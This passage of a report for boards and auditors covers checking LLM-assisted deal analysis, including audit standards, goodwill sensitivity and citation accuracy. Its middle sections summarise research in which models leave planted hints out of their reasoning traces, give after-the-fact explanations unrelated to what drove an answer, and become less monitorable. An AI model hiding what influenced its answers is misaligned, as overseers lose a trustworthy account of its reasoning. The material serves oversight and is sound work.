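The LLM fits best as part of the company's own process. Management chose the tool, wrote the prompt and accepted the answer, so the growth rate is management's assumption and the auditor tests it like any other. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board takes much the same approach in *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025), a web page it describes as non-authoritative. When a company uses AI to produce material information, the page advises auditors to consider the data, assumptions, logic and outputs, and how management reviewed them.

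The page also warns that an AI tool's logic can change and that the auditor may be unable to repeat what it did. If a vendor restricts access to the logic, data and assumptions, and the auditor has no suitable alternative test, the result may be a limitation of scope, which means the auditor could not get the evidence the audit needed and may have to qualify the opinion. A growth rate is unlikely to cause that, because the auditor can estimate one without access to the LLM's logic.

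### Where the standards stand

The IAASB is revising ISA 500, after pausing an earlier attempt so that it could revise the related standards at the same time. In August 2026 it published drafts of ISA 500, ISA 330 (on how auditors respond to risks) and ISA 520 (on analytical procedures), with comments due by 15 December (IAASB, 2026). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards. The proposed start date is at least 18 months after approval, so the new rules would first apply to financial years beginning in about mid-2029. The existing ISA 500 applies until then.

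AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises proposed changes that would require auditors to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, where the current standard only requires them to consider it. The draft lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which of these matter for a given test rather than treat them as a checklist. Information would become audit evidence only once the auditor had applied procedures to it. Boards would benefit from a similar rule, treating even a confident paragraph from an LLM as only information until somebody has checked it.

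Auditors have to evaluate, as far as necessary, the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces. The draft also clarifies that this includes outside information the company has processed or incorporated into its own information system. If an LLM reads ten published market studies and the finance team enters the resulting figures in its forecasting model, those figures would probably count as information the company produced.

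The IAASB decided against writing rules for particular technologies, reasoning that general principles last longer. The draft has an appendix on auditors' own use of technological tools, but auditors probably won't get a special rule on growth rates from LLMs.

The American amendments to AS 1105 and AS 2301 are already in force. According to the PCAOB, they apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so they cover calendar year 2026. They deal with "technology-assisted analysis", which means the auditor's own use of software to analyse electronic information, not the AI that companies use.

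A new paragraph, 10A of AS 1105, requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company gives them in electronic form, and the PCAOB later published worked examples of how to do this, as WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) reports. A typical example is a customer's order that the finance team sends as a PDF, because someone could have altered it before the auditor received it. Australia's AUASB adds that people can now use AI to fabricate such documents, so auditors may need to confirm more facts directly with the third party.

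### The goodwill test a year after the purchase

A year after the deal, the company carries the supplier in its accounts at £200m, including goodwill. The international accounting standard IAS 36 requires the company to compare that figure with what it could recover by selling the supplier or by keeping it. Suppose keeping it is worth more. The finance team expects the supplier to generate £16m of cash next year. It discounts future cash at 9% a year to allow for time and risk, and uses an LLM's figure of 2% for the yearly growth in cash after that, for ever.

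With cash flow *C*, discount rate *r* and growth rate *g*, the value is the sum of all future years:

*C*/(1 + *r*) + *C*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + *C*(1 + *g*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + …

As long as *r* is greater than *g*, this adds up to *C*/(*r* − *g*). The supplier is therefore worth 16/(0.09 − 0.02), or about £229m, which is £29m more than the figure in the accounts.

| Long-run growth | Value of the supplier | Margin over £200m |
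|---|---|---|
| 3% | £267m | £67m |
| 2% | £229m | £29m |
| 1.5% | £213m | £13m |
| 1% | £200m | None |
| 0.5% | £188m | £12m short |
| 0% | £178m | £22m short |

Lowering growth by one percentage point removes the whole margin, and so does raising the discount rate to 10%. Two smaller changes together have the same effect, since cash flow of £15m and growth of 1.5% also give a value of £200m. Few readers would question either of these changes on its own.

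The calculation is simpler than a real one. Companies usually forecast the first few years separately and apply a long-run rate only to the years after that. The long-run rate also has to be much lower than the 6% in the board paper, because no company can outgrow the economy forever.

If the value falls below £200m, the company must write down the goodwill and cannot reverse the write-down later under IAS 36. If a reasonably possible change in a key assumption would eliminate the margin, the company must disclose the size of the margin and how far the assumption would have to move. A finance chief who doesn't want to publish either figure has a reason to prefer 2% to 1%.

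An auditor who tests management's process would recalculate the value, compare the £16m with the budget the board approved, and look for support for the 2% and the 9%. The auditor would also compare the supplier's first-year results with the forecast in the board paper. If management expected 6% growth and got 3%, the auditor would have reason to trust its next forecast less.

The auditor could also estimate the growth rate independently. Suppose the firm's valuation staff study inflation and the supplier's industry and conclude that any rate between 0.5% and 2% would be reasonable. The supplier is then worth between £188m and £229m, which means anything from a £12m write-down to a £29m margin. The auditor would need more evidence to narrow the range before reaching a conclusion. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) records that respondents to its review of ISA 540 reported difficulties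 with developing an auditor's estimate or range, evaluating the results and using experts.

Later events help check only part of the calculation. If the largest customer gives notice two months after the year end, before the auditor signs the opinion, the £16m is in doubt. But two months of sales are almost no evidence of growth over the next thirty years. Later events are much better evidence about the contract list, because most customers who could leave on a change of control will by then have left or stayed, but that evidence arrives after the company has paid.

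### What the auditor asks about the 2%

Management can't support a number by saying that an LLM suggested it, because that only explains where the number came from. If the LLM cited a published forecast, the auditor finds it and checks that it covers the right country, industry and period. If the LLM cited nothing, management has to support the 2% with other evidence. Once management has done that, it no longer matters much that an LLM proposed the number.

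The auditor should also ask how many times the team ran the prompt, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question. If three runs gave 1%, 1.5% and 2% and the team kept the 2%, the team chose the rate, and one of the answers it discarded would have left no margin.

An analyst who asks an LLM for "a long-run growth rate that supports a carrying value of £200m" has told it what to conclude. Even a neutral prompt can follow a long conversation about how unwelcome a write-down would be, so the auditor can ask to see the whole exchange, if the company has kept it.

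Two more questions apply to a growth rate from any source. The auditor asks whether the company uses the same 2% elsewhere, such as in its budget or its forecasts to lenders, because a company that forecasts 1% to its bank and 2% to its shareholders needs to explain the difference. The auditor also asks which other rates management considered and why it rejected them.

A board can ask all this before it votes on the purchase, when the answers can still affect the price.

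### Internal audit

Internal auditors can start the same week, before the deal closes, because they already work for the company and can often see its systems. The Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025, require the head of internal audit to report to the board on the function's work and, at least once a year, to confirm its independence.

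They also require internal auditors to gather information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient. Information is sufficient if a competent, informed person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. Running the LLM's contract search again would be a poor way to meet this test, because a second run may produce a different list, and an identical list may contain the same omissions. If an internal auditor instead compares 60 contracts with the list and records which 60, a colleague can repeat the check.

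For the supplier purchase, internal audit could check whether the two lawyers read the 50 random contracts and whether the figures in the board paper match the files behind them. Most internal audit teams plan their work months ahead, so the audit committee would have to ask for this check specifically.

Internal auditors' independence has limits. They are colleagues of the people whose work they check, and some hope for a job in the finance team later. The standards also presume that an internal auditor's objectivity is impaired when they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Many companies ask internal audit to help write their AI rules, and someone who designed the checks on the contract search is the wrong person to tell the board whether those checks worked.

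### Limited and reasonable assurance

A board that wants a formal outside conclusion on, for example, whether the LLM's list of contracts is complete can commission one under ISAE 3000. This is the IAASB's general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements.

ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to state a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the list is complete in all material respects". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the list is materially incomplete. Directors who read quickly may think the two sentences mean the same thing. A practitioner who asked management some questions and read a few dozen contracts might honestly give the limited-assurance conclusion even though the largest customer's clause was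 missing from the list.

The board should also agree with the practitioner in advance that materiality will be measured by revenue. If the practitioner counts contracts instead, a list that omits one of 120 clauses is over 99% complete, but directors would consider the omission material if the contract containing that clause brings in a fifth of the supplier's revenue.

Nobody can give the same kind of conclusion on the growth forecast. Under ISAE 3400, a separate standard for forecasts, a practitioner can report finding nothing to suggest that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast, but gives no opinion on whether the growth will happen.

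Many boards need something simpler. Under ISRS 4400, the standard for agreed-upon procedures, a firm does exactly what the client asks and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. It might report that it read the contracts of the 100 largest customers in full and that the list omitted two clauses. The directors have to decide what the findings mean, but they know what the firm did. They would usually hire a firm other than the company's auditor, because independence rules restrict the valuation work that auditors may do for audit clients.

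Assurance on AI systems themselves is less developed. The IAASB reports that in June 2026 it discussed adding AI and cybersecurity assurance to the technology matters it monitors, and that by October its staff were still gathering information on how practitioners use ISAE 3000 for various subjects. A vendor that offers an "assurance report" on its LLM should be able to name the standard, the criteria and the level of assurance.

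### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Vendors and consultancies increasingly answer questions about AI with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how an organisation develops or uses AI. It requires an organisation to assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, decide which controls it needs, monitor how they work and correct problems. An outside certification body audits these arrangements and usually returns every year for a shorter visit.

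The certificate is evidence about how the organisation runs its AI work. If the consultancy that studied the supplier's market holds one, it probably has a policy on AI and someone in charge of it. Staff can still ignore a policy, as Deloitte's did in Australia.

A certificate does not cover the recommendation. The certification body never saw the supplier's contracts and had no opinion on the 2%. The standard sets no maximum error rate for an LLM, so a director can't learn from the certificate how often the LLM misses a clause. This kind of certification is quite different from the Financial Reporting Council's idea of it, in which a firm tests one tool for one use.

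A certificate's scope can also be narrow. It might cover a vendor's cloud platform in one country but not the contract-search product the deal team bought. Directors who receive a certificate should ask whose management system it covers, which products and offices are in scope, and whether the vendor will also supply test results for the task in question.

### Cost, timing and who pays

For a large decision, an independent check may cost little compared with the sum at stake. Suppose a lawyer needs half an hour to read a contract and charges £300 an hour. Reading the 840 unread contracts would take 420 hours and cost £126,000, about 0.06% of the £200m price. Five lawyers each reading for seven hours a day would finish in 12 working days.

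Cost is therefore a weaker excuse than time for skipping the check on this deal. A seller with several bidders may allow only a week, and the deal team often finishes its analysis just days before the board meets. The board can save time by hiring the checker when the work begins, so that the lawyers start on the largest contracts while the LLM is still searching the rest. If the lawyers have time to check only 100 contracts, the board will at least know which ones they checked.

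The external auditor checks the work too late to save the £200m, but a finance chief who expects that check has a reason to choose a defensible growth rate now.

Independence is also a matter of degree. The company pays its auditor, its assurance practitioner and its certification body, and each would like to be hired again. This is partly why audit committees, rather than executives, usually oversee the external auditor's appointment. A bank that earns a success fee when the purchase completes is not independent of the deal, even though it is outside the company.

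An independent report also has to reach people who will act on it, which was the problem with KPMG's report at Star Entertainment. If the board commissions a check on the contracts, the checker should report directly to the board.

### When the checker uses a similar model

Supporters of the fourth view assume the checker would make different mistakes from management. That is doubtful if both use LLMs. With a miss rate of 1%, management's LLM had about a 70% chance of missing at least one of the supplier's 120 change-of-control clauses. Suppose a second firm searches the same contracts with its own LLM, which also has a miss rate of 1%.

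If the two LLMs make unrelated mistakes, both will miss the same clause about once in 10,000 times, and the chance that they both miss at least one of the 120 falls to about 1%. If the second LLM misses half of the clauses that the first one missed, the chance is about 45%. If both firms use the same LLM with much the same prompt, and it fails on the same contracts each time, the chance stays at 70% and the second search is a waste of money. The board would get an equally reassuring report in all three cases.

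A growth rate is even more exposed to this problem. Two LLMs may have learned from the same published forecasts, so they may both suggest 2% for the same reason. An auditor who asks a chatbot "is 2% reasonable?" has also brought management's number into what should be an independent estimate. The auditor would do better to ask for a range before looking at management's figure, and better still to start from the inflation and industry data.

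LLMs do not always agree, however. When the accountants' body ICAEW had several AI tools set materiality, the size of error that matters in an audit, one used 5% of profit before tax. Microsoft's Copilot used 0.75% of revenue and gave a vague reason that may have been a hallucination, according to ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms*. This was one small test, so it is weak evidence of how often current models share an error, but it does show how an auditor can use disagreement between models to decide where to look.

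Auditors already use AI. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) describes a survey in which half of the finance leaders said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit. But they are the auditors' clients, and have little chance to see what an auditor missed. Regulators who inspect audit files, however, have found that auditors do not consistently check the data that goes into their technological tools, whether the tools work as designed, or whether the output serves the purpose of the test, according to the IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (May 2025).

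The same edition asks whether auditors must always understand how a tool turns inputs into outputs, or whether evaluating the usefulness of the outputs is sometimes enough. Evaluating the output seems enough for a contract search, since anyone can compare the list with the contracts, but with a growth rate, the auditor would be judging one unexplained number by another. The IAASB is also publishing four guides, which add no new requirements, on how audit firms should manage the quality of their AI tools. ISCA's *International News* (2026) reports that the first came out in November 2026, and IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* says the others are due during 2027.

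A board that commissions a second opinion should therefore ask the checker which LLM it used, if any, and what its staff read themselves. If both firms used an LLM to search the supplier's contracts, the lawyers should concentrate on contracts that neither LLM flagged, starting with those of the largest customers. A shared mistake would do the most damage there, and comparing the two lists would not reveal it.

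## Can a model's explanation show how a recommendation was reached?

A finance chief who does not know why the LLM proposed 9% growth for the supplier can ask it. It will give reasons such as rising demand, loyal customers and a strong order book, which may end up in the board paper or in her answer to a director. These sound like an analyst's reasons, and some may be good ones. But the LLM generated them after it had produced the 9% figure, and they may have had nothing to do with how it reached that figure.

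### Explanation, reasoning trace and source trail

An LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial written partly for managers, describes each step. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the system converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step.

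When the finance chief asks "why 9%?", the 9% is already part of the model's input, and the model produces text that plausibly follows the question. Nothing in this procedure makes the model retrieve whatever produced the number, so its explanation is at most an argument that somebody can check.

A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before its answer. The model uses this text as input when it computes the answer, so the trace can influence the result. A trace is therefore evidence of how the model reached its answer, though it may be incomplete or misleading. It can also be hard to obtain, since the companies behind the leading commercial models generally do not publish the full text.

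A source trail can prove that a published study forecasts 9% growth, but it cannot show how the model arrived at that number. The proof would be just as good if the model had never used the study and an analyst had added the link later.

"How did you reach this?" combines two questions: what caused the LLM to produce 9% rather than 6%, and what reason there is to believe 9%. A board mostly needs the reason, but the cause matters if something improper influenced the number, such as a prompt that included the figure needed to justify the deal.

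### The case for asking anyway

The Financial Reporting Council suggests building AI tools that explain their outputs, so that people don't misinterpret them. The explanation could include the chain of thought and references to the information considered. Suppose the trace for the contract search shows that the system looked for the phrase "change of control" in the smaller contracts and did nothing else with them. Even a lawyer who didn't trust the trace would see that the search could miss a clause about "transfer of ownership", and could look for one.

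Asking for references may also improve the output. The regulator gives the example of a tool that summarises board minutes, and reasons that an LLM is less likely to invent material if it has to cite a source for everything.

Explanations can also expose mistakes. If the LLM justifies 9% by stating that the supplier's sales have grown by 9% a year since 2021, anyone with the accounts can see that the true figure is 5%. But a sensible explanation is not good evidence that the growth rate is sound, because an LLM can write one for almost any rate, including a rate it picked up from a careless prompt.

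None of this requires the trace to show accurately how the model reached its answer. The regulator recommends explanations for the more modest purpose of helping people understand an output.

### What researchers learned by planting hints

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. They cannot observe that directly, so many of them ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

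Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the best-known study of this kind in 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which used six types of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so a director has no reason to be reassured by a trace that runs to several pages.

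The way developers train these models may be part of the cause. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that training for models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewards correct answers in the right format, without directly considering the content of the reasoning trace. The model learns to produce text that helps it reach correct answers, but that text may not be a valid derivation of them.

Both models in Anthropic's study are now old, and Young's experiment suggests that the study's low rates do not apply to every model. He gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download), using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the trace acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted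 its rate better than its size did.

These percentages depend partly on how the responses are classified. Young found that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Multiple-choice science questions are also very different from a growth forecast. But sycophancy hints, which suggest the answer the user wants, can easily appear in a deal team's prompts, and models acknowledged them only 53.9% of the time. An analyst who writes "the price is £200m and we need at least 8% growth to justify it" gives the model much the same hint, even without meaning to.

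If the trace then contains the sentence "the user needs at least 8%", the board has learned something important. The board can conclude little from the sentence's absence, because the traces in Young's study left out nearly half of the sycophancy hints that had changed an answer.

Board papers usually include the model's answer but not its reasoning trace. A keyword search found acknowledgements of influence in roughly 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. The search is crude, since it can count a trace that contains the right word but no acknowledgement, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

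### Asking the model why

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested both reasoning traces and the explanations models give afterwards. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in more than 99% of the lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the trace that gave a reason for leaving Einstein out, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were plausible (pseudoscientists have exploited his name) and others absurd (he was human, and the model hates humans).

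Before the sentences were inserted, the expected item appeared in over 99% of answers across 50 such questions. With an absurd reason in the trace, it appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 8% of the answers from each of two Qwen models. A trace can therefore affect a model's answer.

The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. The table gives the share of replies that acknowledged the inserted reason.

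| Model | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Most of the other replies gave a respectable reason unrelated to the inserted one, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only clear acknowledgements and appear to have asked the question in all 30,000 samples, including those in which the model had kept the item. Excluding those samples could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate to about 60% for plausible reasons, but only to about 7% for absurd ones.

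The finance chief's three paragraphs are an explanation of this kind. If the real cause of the 9% was embarrassing, such as the sentence about the price, the explanation is the least likely place for her to find it.

### When a trace deserves more weight

Reasoning traces seem to be more faithful when the model cannot do the task without them, according to two studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). If an LLM has to multiply the supplier's order book by a renewal rate and add new sales, the intermediate figures probably matter to the result, and an analyst can check each one. If the 9% figure was effectively fixed at the start, the rest of the trace may have had no effect on it.

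*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked for such padding in nine open-weight models. It estimated from each model's internal state when the model had settled on an answer, and compared that with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two often differed, most commonly because the model went on "reasoning" after it had settled. The models were fairly small, and the method measures only timing. The paper concludes that traces are a useful but imperfect means of oversight.

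Newer models will not necessarily have more informative traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* suggests a similar decrease for GPT-6 Astra's successor.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful trace can contain a bad argument. If the LLM reached its 9% forecast by extending two unusually good years, a faithful trace shows the board that mistake.

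### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A sceptical director might skip the explanations and ask management to run the forecast again. The second answer may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the supplier.

Much of the variation is deliberate. The system usually picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. One different token early in a forecast can change everything after it. At a temperature of zero, the system should always pick the most probable token, but its answers can still vary.

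The remaining cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer rounded to whole numbers after every step, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first would give 1,001. A vendor's servers process many customers' prompts in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The growth rate in the board paper may therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

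Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* drew attention to the effect of batches in September 2025 and offered a fix that keeps the order of additions constant. A forum summary of the same title reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs before the fix and one after it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source system for running LLMs, adopted the method.

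The fix made the servers slower. In a test reported by *LLM-42* (2026), one customer's request for repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reduced this penalty by filling empty places in the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. In tests, the system always gave identical outputs and processed 15% to 324% more text than the earlier type of fix. The guarantee holds only for the same model, settings, hardware and software, so a vendor that replaces its chips may also change the answer.

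*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a tractable engineering problem, and that seems right for a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. A company that uses a vendor's shared service usually can't control the conditions that exact repeatability requires. Hydari and Iqbal note that if an agentic system also searches the web, somebody has to save the pages it found, because the same search next month will return different ones.

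### What a second run shows

An exact repeat proves that a particular model, given a particular prompt, produces the text in the file. That is useful if a director suspects that someone edited the output. It does not make the forecast more likely to be right, because an exact repeat also reproduces any errors in the original, such as a misread study.

A system can be very repeatable and still be of little use, so consistency alone is a poor reason to rely on one. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) analysed 2,957 runs of AI systems on invented financial tasks. One system, Granite 3.3, reached the same decision every time on all 50 of its cases without looking anything up. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), two small models gave fully consistent answers on financial tasks at temperature zero, while a much larger one had a consistency of 12.5%.

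Khatchadourian also found that a model can reach the same answer through different steps. On a task about faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision across three runs in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, about a negative share price, all three runs ended in a decision to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that refers a problem to a person. If management reports that it ran the contract search twice with the same result, a director could ask whether the system opened the same contracts both times.

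Directors should also ask how many runs there were. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs of the same system will all agree only 43% of the time.

When an analysis involves judgement, the spread of results over many runs is more informative than repeating it once. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models a task that a manager might give a junior analyst. The models had to combine 12 years of Canadian government appointment records, calculate how often departments reappointed people, and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. Across 480 attempts, the estimated relationship varied in size and direction, even between runs with identical settings. Most runs still led to the conclusion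 that there was no statistically significant relationship, but a few could have led to the opposite one. The differences came largely from small choices about sorting and missing values, which a reader of the final chart would not see.

More recent models also vary between runs. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had models judge from identical data whether investment returns were predictable. For the three strongest models it reports on, three runs of the same model reached the same conclusion in 70% to 85% of cases.

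Answers to "why" questions may be less stable than answers to "what" questions. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek the same 44 questions about one academic paper eight times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of the answers averaged 0.75 for descriptive questions, such as which data the paper used, and 0.66 for all questions. The explanatory answers varied more than the descriptive ones. A finance chief who asks "why 9%?" twice may get two different sets of reasons for the same number.

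For the supplier, management could run the growth prompt 20 times. If the answers range from 4% to 11%, the 9% was one draw from a wide range, and the board paper should give the range. If all 20 answers are 9%, the number is stable, but it may still come from one optimistic study that the LLM used every time.

In a better experiment, based on the researchers' method, the analyst runs the prompt 20 times with the sentence about the £200m price and 20 times without it. If the typical answer falls from 9% to 6% without the price, the price influenced the forecast, even if neither the explanation nor the trace mentions it. The test takes an analyst an hour or two and is probably the best evidence a company can produce for itself of how the forecast was reached.

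### How often citations support the claim

A source trail avoids most of these difficulties because a reader can check the cited documents. However, AI research tools often cite real sources for claims that those sources do not support.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC in the United States tested the web citations in research reports written by 14 models. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows some of the results.

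| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Suppose the market research on the supplier contains 40 claims with citations. About nine would lack support at the best rate in the table, and about 24 at the worst. An analyst who only checks that each link opens a page about the right industry would miss almost all the unsupported claims.

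When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The shares of working links and on-topic sources stayed above 92%. If a consultancy promotes its AI tool as having consulted hundreds of sources, the board therefore has reason to check more of them.

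The study probably overstates the problem somewhat. An LLM did the marking, after the researchers had compared 50 to 100 of its verdicts with their own. When one citation followed several sentences, the method applied it to all of them, although it may have belonged only to the last. Other measurements are more favourable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which between 78% and 94% of citations supported their claims, and another from 2026 in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different questions and definitions, so none of these figures is a general error rate. Onweller and colleagues also tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better. But even if 94% of citations supported their claims, two or three of the 40 claims would be unsupported,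 and one of them could be the growth rate.

### People also give reasons after the fact

People's explanations can be unreliable too. Psychologists have known for decades that people give sincere, confident reasons for choices that something else influenced. An analyst who knows that the chief executive wants the deal may settle on 9% first and then find evidence for it, without realising they worked in that order.

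Human analysis varies too. Cui and Alexander describe an experiment in which 29 research teams examined the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A board that commissions one forecast from one consultancy also sees only one of the results that different analysts might reach, and it rarely asks what others would have found.

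The analyst can be wrong about her own motives, but she at least remembers doing the work. An LLM has a different advantage, since management can run it again without the £200m price in the prompt, whereas the analyst can't redo her work without knowing the price.

The comparison suggests that boards have trusted human explanations too much, and that the remedy is similar for people and models. A board should ask for evidence that would support the growth rate no matter who or what proposed it. It should ask how the rate was reached only if it suspects that something skewed it, and then it should check the prompts and repeated runs before it considers anyone's stated reasons.

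### What to accept for the growth forecast

Suppose the directors receive all three kinds of account of the 9% figure. The explanation cites rising demand, loyal customers and a strong order book. The trace mentions an industry study and, halfway down, the growth needed to justify the price. The source trail links the 9% to page 14 of that study.

| Account | A board can accept it as | A board should not accept it as |
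|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A list of arguments for someone to check | Evidence of what produced the 9%, or of its accuracy |
| Reasoning trace | A source of leads, especially signs of pressure, wrong inputs or a narrow search | Proof that nothing else influenced the 9% |
| Source trail, once a person has read the sources | Evidence that the sources support the claims | Evidence that the LLM used the sources, or that the growth will happen |

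The explanation contains one claim worth checking against the company's own records, "a strong order book". The signed orders support growth of 6%, and only for next year. The trace gives the directors a reason to ask for the prompt and for runs without the price. An analyst who follows the source trail finds on page 14 that 9% is the study's most optimistic case, which neither the explanation nor the trace showed.

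That is enough for the board to reject 9% as the expected rate without finding out why the LLM proposed it. The finance chief's 6% has to meet the same test. Signed orders support it for one year, but past growth was slightly lower, at 5%, so she has to explain in the meeting why she expects the supplier to do better than it has since 2021.

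## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

All four views depend on someone noticing the errors in AI-assisted analysis. The finance chief has to recognise a bad forecast before she vouches for it, and the independent lawyer has to find the clause that everyone else missed. A disclosure statement is only as useful as the checking it describes, and even a well-tested tool needs people to review its output. Deloitte's staff reviewed the citations in the Australian report, but false ones still reached the client.

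Reviewers can trust a machine's output too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it came from a machine, even though the same person would accept identical advice from a human.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a summary of research on automation bias, separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag. A finance chief makes an error of commission if she wrongly accepts 9% growth because the LLM proposed it, and an error of omission if she approves a list of contracts that leaves out the largest customer. Algorithm aversion would lead her to ignore a correct warning about that customer from the LLM that she would have acted on from a lawyer.

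Most of the experiments on auditors and executives measured how far people moved towards a machine's answer, and only a few included an error for them to find.

### Auditors who inherit an analysis

The most useful experiment for a board tested auditors and did not involve AI. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) gave 173 senior auditors in the Netherlands an invented case about a company division with growing sales. Four of the five charts the auditors received fitted the sales figures, but one showed a sharp fall in measures such as staff numbers and floor space. That chart was a red flag for fraud, because a division that shrinks while its sales grow may be inventing the sales.

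Some of the auditors had first worked on developing the charts, while others learned that a colleague had made them. Everyone then saw the same five charts and supporting data, so the auditors who had worked on the charts had no extra information about the division.

Of the auditors who had worked on the charts, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, a press release about the published study. Only 26% of those who inherited the charts from a colleague said more work was needed. In another group, which also received a memo explaining how the colleague had developed the charts, 34% followed up.

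The researchers attribute the gap to psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. In the £200m purchase, almost nobody would feel that way about the contract list. The analyst got it from the LLM, and the finance chief got it from the analyst and gave the directors one line about it.

Three reviewers who inherited an analysis would together be only slightly more likely to pursue the red flag than one person who had helped to build it. If each had a 26% chance of pursuing it and decided independently, at least one would do so 59% of the time (1 − 0.74³). But reviewers in a company are unlikely to decide independently, because each knows that the previous one approved the work.

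The memo resembles a statement of how AI was used. In this experiment, readers who learned how carefully someone had prepared the analysis followed up more often, although they might have been expected to relax. The improvement was small, however. It closed eight points of the 28-percentage-point gap between the groups, which amounts to a handful of auditors in groups of a few dozen. Nearly half of the auditors who had built the charts also failed to act on the red flag.

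### When the AI contradicts management

Some audit firms have AI systems that value a client's assets and may disagree with the client. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave some auditors contradictory evidence from their firm's AI system and gave others the same evidence from a human specialist. Auditors who received it from the AI proposed smaller corrections to management's figure, particularly when management had used relatively objective inputs.

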